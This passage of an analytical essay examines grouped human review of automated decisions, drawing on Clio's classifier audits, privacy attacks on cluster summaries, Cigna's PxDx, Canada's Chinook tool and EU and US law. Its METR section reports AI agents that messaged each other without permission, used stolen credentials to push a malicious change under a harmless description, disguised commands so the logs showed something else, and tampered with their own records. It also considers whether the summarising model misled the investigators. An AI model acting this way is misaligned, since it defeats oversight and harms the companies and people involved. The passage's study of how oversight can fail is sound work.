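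### Using groups to check another AI system

Clio comes closest to grouped review of AI decisions when Anthropic uses it to check its safety classifiers, which flag conversations as harmful. A version of Claude rated each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Tamkin and colleagues then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and staff examined groups where the measures disagreed.

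In some groups, the classifiers raised many false alarms. They often flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain personal details. In other groups they flagged too little, often missing translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, though some of the unflagged conversations may have been acceptable.

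This worked because the classifiers' mistakes were related to topic, so grouping by topic brought many of them together. Including both flagged and unflagged conversations in the sample also helped. A review of expense refusals could copy the method by including approved claims and having a second model rate how doubtful each decision looks. The reviewer would start with the groups where the ratings and the decisions disagree most.

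The second model's ratings can also be wrong. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct for this comparison because they had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 200 conversations. If Claude and the classifiers misjudge a group in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the error. Showing the reviewer a few random examples from groups where Claude and the classifiers agree would give the reviewer some chance of noticing it.

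### Rare cases and minimum group sizes

The minimum group size that Clio uses to protect privacy would also hide a new form of misuse that only two people had tried. For safety investigations, Clio therefore keeps the small groups, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic lets only a small number of authorised people see these results. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. One reason is that k-means assigns every conversation to a group, so an isolated case may end up with 99 ordinary conversations under a title that describes the ordinary ones.

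*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) illustrates how much variety a minimum group size can hide. In a test with 3,000 invented conversations, publishing only groups of at least 25 cut the number of groups from 54 to 32. The 22 omitted groups contained about 7% of the text strings that Mehta had planted in the conversations, so they probably held a similarly small share of the conversations.

### Private details in group summaries

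Mehta mainly wanted to test whether group summaries reveal personal information, using planted strings such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers. Summaries that quoted example conversations exposed at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Setting a minimum group size and deleting recognisable patterns reduced this number to zero.

The deletion rules included patterns designed to match the planted strings, which makes the result less reassuring. Real conversations can identify someone in less predictable ways, such as by describing their job and town. The experiment also used simple software to produce the summaries, whereas a language model may copy less or reveal a detail in different words.

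In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could learn a patient's disease from group summaries written by language models. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real chats from a public dataset and invented chats about patients' illnesses. The outsider knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add chats to the data.

When the copy of Clio used Claude models, the outsider identified the disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts. With three other families of models, the outsider identified it for between 42% and 81% of patients.

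Larger datasets gave more protection but did not remove the risk. In a further test with Claude models, the outsider knew five of a patient's symptoms and named a disease only when a summary revealed one. The share of patients whose disease they named fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. With 100,000 chats, every disease they named was correct, while guessing was right about 53% of the time for the same patients.

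Tamkin and colleagues audited a Clio run of 5,000 conversations. They found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries of individual conversations, and none of the group summaries. The audit measured accidental leaks, whereas Annamalai and colleagues studied deliberate attempts to cause them.

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the risk, Anthropic acknowledged it overall, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and described improvements it was considering. The risk matters more now because more people see Clio's results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside institutions ran studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights. An outside audit of that programme failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider that researchers,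 or people they know, might add conversations to influence the results.

These findings matter for grouped review even when the summaries stay inside a company, because the people under review write much of the text that the model summarises, and some of them could word it to influence the summary. Sumers and colleagues kept their exact summarising prompt secret to make such attacks harder.

Removing private details can also remove evidence. For example, "Approved by the finance director on 3 May" identifies a person, but a reviewer needs it to decide the claim. An employer could give the reviewer the full details and send a redacted version to anyone who needs only the overall pattern.

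### Reading 70,000 messages from AI agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the method used by investigators who, in the summer of 2026, had to read messages that OpenAI's agents had exchanged without permission during a cyber-security test. The records contained over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

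At ten seconds each, the messages and files alone would have taken about 194 hours, more than three people could manage in six ten-hour days. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. The main steps were as follows:

1. Software joined fragments into complete files and used text patterns to sort messages by type, such as questions, results and requests to wait.
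2. A language model searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people. It listed relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. For each behaviour, an AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, then wrote up its conclusions with examples.
4. The investigators read some of these write-ups and checked selected passages in the originals. They also read some passages chosen at random.

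Each write-up served as a group summary, and the checked passages were its exemplars. Selecting random entries as well as the highest-rated ones gave some protection if the model rated important entries too low, but neither selection could include an entry the model had failed to list.

Many messages were too short to understand alone, so the team linked messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. A model then used that context to sort each message by project. An AI agent had drawn up 56 categories, which the investigators combined into broader ones. They merged two of the broad categories because the model could not reliably tell them apart. An expense reviewer could likewise merge "no valid receipt" and "insufficient evidence" if the software kept confusing them.

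### A small sample that revealed missing records

The first set contained only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the agents' attack on another company. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the agents who had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the AI agent found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six of the 15, but the other nine were still missing.

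OpenAI then supplied a larger, overlapping set, and METR repeated the check with another 100 messages. This time, the AI agent found the exact action behind 93 and a probable author for six more. With one failure in 100, up to nearly 5% of messages could still have come from agents outside the set, at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that the AI agent traced the messages correctly.

A reviewer of expense refusals could test a filtered set of cases the same way, by checking how many of the mistakes found in a separate random sample the filtered set includes.

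### What the AI readers got wrong

The AI agents produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators had little time to read the results of several searches. Condensing the transcripts had created another large body of text, and readers had to decide which parts to trust.

Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had tampered with their own records found 96 cases but missed others that METR already knew about.

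The summaries also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents they described. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to another company's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised this transcript did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When METR had a second AI agent check the summary, the second agent suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious.

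METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that without AI the investigation would have been impossible in the available time. It also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled the investigators. Other copies of the same model were among the agents under investigation.

Even a perfect summary would have repeated some false information, because in roughly 7% of the transcripts agents had disguised at least one command so that the record showed a different one from what ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but they show why a reviewer may need records that the agent cannot alter.

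False descriptions would be a particular problem for anyone who approves agents' actions in groups before they happen. Suppose an agent proposes 250 changes to a company's software and describes each as "correct spelling in comments", but one of them sends customer data to an outside server. Grouping by description would put that change with the 249 harmless ones, and a reviewer who read ten at random would probably miss it. Software could instead group the changes by which files they edit and whether they add a network connection, which would separate the harmful one. The operator needs to catch it before approving the group, because the company cannot recall data once it has been sent.

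## Bulk sign-off in insurance and immigration

Institutions were approving decisions in bulk long before language models could write reasons for them. At Cigna, a US health insurer, doctors used a system called PxDx to sign claim denials in batches. Canadian immigration officers use a spreadsheet tool called Chinook to view many visa applications together and draft refusals. There is no evidence that either tool uses a learned model to write reasons. PxDx works from a list that people drew up, and Chinook supplies standard sentences. But both give one reviewer many similar cases, and there is some record of how reviewers handled them.

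### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how this worked at Cigna, using internal records and interviews with former staff. Cigna had a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. Software checked each claim against the list and sent it to a company doctor for denial if the procedure was not listed for the diagnosis. The doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, which one former Cigna doctor said took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

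According to the records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes a case, the pace assumed for the expense claims, the same reviews would have taken 15,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about three years of full-time work at three minutes each.

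Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. But Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, and its account conflicts with that of Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system. He said PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Muney was defending the system as efficient, so he had little reason to exaggerate the lack of review.

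PxDx made it profitable to deny claims that Cigna had previously paid without reading. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. At $200 each, proper reviews of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials were expected to save.

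In its presentation, Cigna acknowledged some harm, including higher bills for patients, but the company would keep the savings. An organisation that applies the earlier break-even rule but counts only its own costs will read too few cases.

### Waiting for people to appeal

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test, which had confirmed his own doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter referred to van Terheyden's records, so reviewing a case individually does not guarantee a sound decision either.

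Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and patients appealed those at the same 5% rate, appeals would bring 1,500 mistakes to a reviewer's attention and leave 28,500 undiscovered. The rate may be even lower across US health insurers. PBS reported that customers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021.

Successful appeals are also a poor guide to how many denials are wrong. According to a congressional letter to Cigna, described in a later ProPublica report, about 80% of one set of refusals to authorise treatment in advance were overturned on appeal. That rate cannot be applied to PxDx, because those denials were of a different kind and people are more likely to contest a refusal when they have good grounds.

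Cigna could have learned more by having doctors read 300 random denials in full. Even at half an hour each, this would have taken only 150 hours. ProPublica saw monthly scorecards that recorded how many PxDx cases each doctor cleared, but it mentions no figure for how many the doctors got wrong.

Two Cigna members sued the company in a California federal court in July 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they accused Cigna of failing to carry out the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, while Cigna said it used the technology to verify coding. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some claims but let others proceed, including the argument that the members' insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, whom software could not replace. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling did not establish how PxDx worked.

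Whether a claim is rejected for its coding or on medical grounds matters for group rulings. The patient's file is unlikely to change the verdict on an invalid code, but it often contains the only details that show whether a test was medically necessary. According to ProPublica, the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid automatically block payment of wrongly coded claims but do not automatically reject claims on medical grounds.

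### A spreadsheet of visa applications

Chinook became public through court documents. The Logic reported that immigration officers had created it to process applications quickly, and that it could flag applications as risky and suggest standard text for refusal letters. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada piloted the tool in 2018 and launched it in 2019, according to the department's briefing for Parliament, *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022). Officers may use it for visitor visas, study permits and work permits.

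Chinook copies information from the department's main case system into a spreadsheet. According to a department affidavit summarised in Meurrens's *Chinook*, officers can see several applications on one screen and complete administrative steps in batches. Canada's Federal Court describes two of the tool's modules in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). One arranges details such as age and marital status in columns, and officers can open the application documents while using it. The other offers prewritten reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt to the applicant.

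The department says that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations, and that officers review applications as thoroughly as before. In a sample study in December 2020, it measured an efficiency gain of 18% to 30%, partly because officers spent less time waiting for screens to load. That is much smaller than the cuts of more than 90% in the DeepCASE tests, and would be consistent with officers still opening most files. The briefing includes no measure of whether the refusals were right.

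Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes a system, separate from Chinook, that helps decide which applications an officer sees. It picks out simple applications for faster processing and sorts the rest by complexity, but never refuses an application or recommends refusal. In Chinook itself, experienced officers can add warnings about trends, as well as keywords for applications that may need a quick answer, such as those for weddings. The department's updated briefing, *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), says it does not track the use of these warnings and keywords globally. Without such figures, it would be hard to notice if a warning was leading officers to refuse sound applications.

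| | PxDx | Chinook |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | A batch of claims marked for denial, without patient records | Details of several applications in a spreadsheet |
| Whether the file could be opened | Doctors signed without opening it | Yes, alongside the spreadsheet |
| Who grouped the cases | Software, using Cigna's list | The department assigns each officer's workload, and separate software sorts by complexity |
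| What the reviewer ruled on | A batch | One application at a time, according to the department |
| What the organisation measured | Cases cleared by each doctor | Efficiency |
| How errors surfaced | Appeals by patients | Challenges in court |

PxDx was close to a pure group ruling, except that nobody read any exemplars. Chinook groups what officers see and standardises what they write, but officers are still supposed to make a separate decision for each applicant. Applicants who go to court often argue that the officer did not really make one.

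### When standard reasons fail in court

A Canadian court reviewing a visa refusal usually asks whether the decision was reasonable, not whether the applicant deserved the visa. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, this includes checking that the reasons lead logically from the evidence to the result. In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Federal Court applied this test to a man who objected that AI had helped to refuse his work permit. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, although the immigration department denies that its Chinook software uses AI. He held that this made no difference, because an officer had made the decision and the only question was whether it was reasonable.

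Applicants can still challenge the use of Chinook. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, explain that an applicant has to connect the tool to a specific error, such as ignored evidence. The applicant in *Raja* (2023) failed because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important.

*Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) shows how standard reasons can fail an unusual case. Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to work in tourism, and wanted to study hotel management so that she could open a resort on her family's land in Iran. An officer refused her a study permit in three standard sentences: she already had a higher qualification, the course seemed redundant, and it cost too much. These might be fair objections to many applications, but they make little sense for somebody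 changing careers. The Federal Court concluded that the officer had apparently picked out a few facts, ticked the matching boxes and missed the point of her application. The court did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but warned that a tool that gives officers a "truncated vision" of an application may lead to unreasonable decisions.

In *Mehrara*, the Federal Court overturned another refusal that didn't answer the applicant's evidence, but found no evidence that Chinook had restricted the officer's judgment. The applicants had asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers consider all the evidence. The court declined, saying that the presence or absence of analysis in the written reasons was enough to show whether an officer had considered something important. The judge did criticise the department for deleting everything Chinook produces each day, since later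 cases may need those records, especially where the tool has displayed a warning.

The applicant in *Ilyas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025) noticed that three entries in his file had the same timestamp, to the second, and argued that Chinook had probably been used to make the decision without an officer. The Federal Court found no evidence for this, but it overturned the refusal because the officer had written only that the applicant's business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated" and had not explained why.

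Repeated wording is sometimes justified. Mondaq describes a case in which the court accepted nearly identical refusals for members of one family because their applications relied on the same documents. A single ruling can cover cases like these with little loss. But a court that examines one refusal at a time cannot easily notice that an officer has given the same reason to hundreds of people whose circumstances differ.

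Courts in these cases treat the written reasons as evidence that somebody read the file. This works fairly well when officers who haven't read it use a standard sentence, which is easy to recognise. But a language model could write a paragraph about Khosravi's tour-guiding and her family's land for an officer who had never opened her application. The reasons would respond to her evidence, and a court would find it much harder to tell that the officer had not considered it.

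In May 2026, Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* reported that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada already uses AI to generate summaries for officers. The department said that AI plays no role in its decisions and that trained officers make every refusal after a full human review. Applicants can now see more of the reasoning. According to the department's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), it has sent officers' notes with most refusals of temporary applications since July 2025 and of permanent residence since May 2026.

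Immigration cases in the Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025. Some lawyers partly blame automation and what one called "canned lines" in refusals, while the department points to record numbers of applications and decisions. The rise in cases isn't enough to show who is right, because if refusals rose as fast, each refusal would be no more likely to end up in court than before. Copied refusals can still lead to repeat litigation, which a calculation of reading time leaves out. One lawyer described winning a case, after which the next officer copied the first refusal and repeated its mistake, and the client had to go back to court.

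### Whether a group ruling counts as human review

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers often call for human oversight without stating who reviews the decisions, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule them. The laws also differ on these points, so the same group ruling could satisfy one law and break another.

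Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In guidelines finalised in 2018, EU data-protection regulators say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

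A reviewer who reads ten files out of 250 has not considered all the relevant data on the other 240. The group ruling might count as human involvement in the ten decisions, but it is hard to see how it could in the rest. The EU's Court of Justice made the position stricter in December 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same logic, an AI system's refusal could be the real decision if reviewers nearly always uphold it.

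Article 22 allows some fully automated decisions, for example where the person has given explicit consent or the decision is necessary for a contract. The organisation must then usually let people request human intervention and contest the result. Grouped review could serve as an extra check in these cases, as long as anyone who objects gets an individual review. Article 22 may not apply to small matters. Losing £60 on a hotel bill, for example, would probably not affect most employees significantly enough.

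Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more favourable to group rulings. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output in a particular case and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to confirm every output, except for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

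A grouped review could therefore meet Article 14 if the reviewer can open any case and reverse a single decision without overturning the whole group. A reviewer with only a summary and an "approve all" button would struggle to do either. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The new dates, reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), are 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes examining visa applications, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

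Software like PxDx or Chinook might fall outside the Act even if a European organisation used it. The Act's definition of AI does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. For private health insurance, the list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment but not claims handling.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that health insurers use to review medical necessity, so insurers cannot avoid it by using a simple matching list. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

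A group ruling cannot meet that standard for unread files, however large the random sample. A doctor who read 112 of 250 files and found no errors would have good statistical evidence about the rest, but would still have made only 112 lawful denials. The law is less restrictive of group approvals, because its ban on decisions by software covers denying, delaying or changing care. State insurance law generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, even when an insurer such as Cigna administers them.

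### The case for some rubber-stamping

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) discusses US law professor Adam Samaha's argument that approving decisions with little thought is sometimes justified. Samaha's reasons include achieving "decision quality at tolerable cost" and coping with too much work.

An agency with 1,000 hours to decide 10,000 cases could give each one six minutes. If its officers instead spent one minute on each of 9,000 routine cases, they would have 51 minutes for each of the other 1,000. Applicants with difficult cases might be much better off, and those with routine ones might lose little. But this works only if the agency can tell which cases are routine. Khosravi's application probably looked routine to an officer who saw only her degrees and her chosen course.

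It also matters whether anyone has studied the case before the reviewer signs off. A judge who signs a careful clerk's draft relies on the clerk's study of the case. According to Muney, no doctor or nurse at Cigna had looked at a PxDx claim before the company denied it, so the signature could not reflect anyone's judgment of the patient. A defender of PxDx would have to show that the list alone was accurate enough, which would again require checking a sample of files.

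Pasquale objects to rubber-stamping even when the drafts are good. He cites *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a development on land that some Aboriginal women considered sacred. The law required the minister to consider people's submissions, but he relied on a summary of important ones. One judge wrote that "a mere summary of them cannot suffice", because the minister would be considering somebody else's view of them. A reviewer who upholds 250 refusals from a group summary is in the same position as the minister.

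He accepts limits to this principle. A minister need not read every page of a 700-page submission, though the main arguments deserve direct attention. Simple or low-stakes decisions, such as fining a driver caught on camera running a red light, need little explanation. If there are too many serious cases for one person to consider, he would appoint more decision-makers or let the minister delegate.

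Pasquale's main concern is software that also writes the reasons. Nevada planned to have an AI model draft rulings on unemployment benefits, with a human referee reviewing every draft. This would cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. Experts warned that a court might be unable to substitute its own judgment for the referee's on appeal, so a mistake the referee missed could become very hard to correct.

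Some people compare a model that drafts decisions to a clerk. Pasquale replies that a model only predicts words and has no experience of the world, and that in some countries the law requires the decision-maker's own attention whoever writes the draft. The first argument depends on disputed claims about what language models can do. The legal argument would hold even if the model's drafts were better than a clerk's, but it has less force in the US, where courts put more weight on whether an agency can explain its decision than on whether an official personally considered the submissions.

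A duty to think is hard to enforce. Samaha considered "thoughtfulness audits" but doubted that auditors could define rubber-stamping or prove it had happened, and noted that the audits would cost money. Time records can expose extreme cases, such as 1.2 seconds for a medical decision, but they cannot show whether a reviewer who spent three minutes on a file was paying attention. Planting known mistakes among the cases, as suggested earlier for the exemplars, would test whether reviewers notice errors without requiring anyone to judge how hard they thought.

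One possible compromise is to approve people in groups but refuse them individually. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) discuss US disability benefits, where software already searches claims for the names of certain grave illnesses to speed up those cases. Of one year's applications, officials allowed 36% at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people waited for benefits they eventually received. Pasquale and Malgieri would accept more advanced software that approves urgent claims without written reasons, but not AI-written reasons that make such decisions look properly justified. Some payments would go to people who did not qualify, for instance because they still had a job.

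This rule would save almost no work in a review of the 10,000 refused expense claims. About 9,800 were correctly refused, and somebody would have to read each one before upholding the refusal. The rule would help more at the first stage, when the employer is processing all the claims. Software could pay the clear ones in groups, a reviewer could sample those payments for mistakes, and people could spend their time on the claims the employer might refuse.
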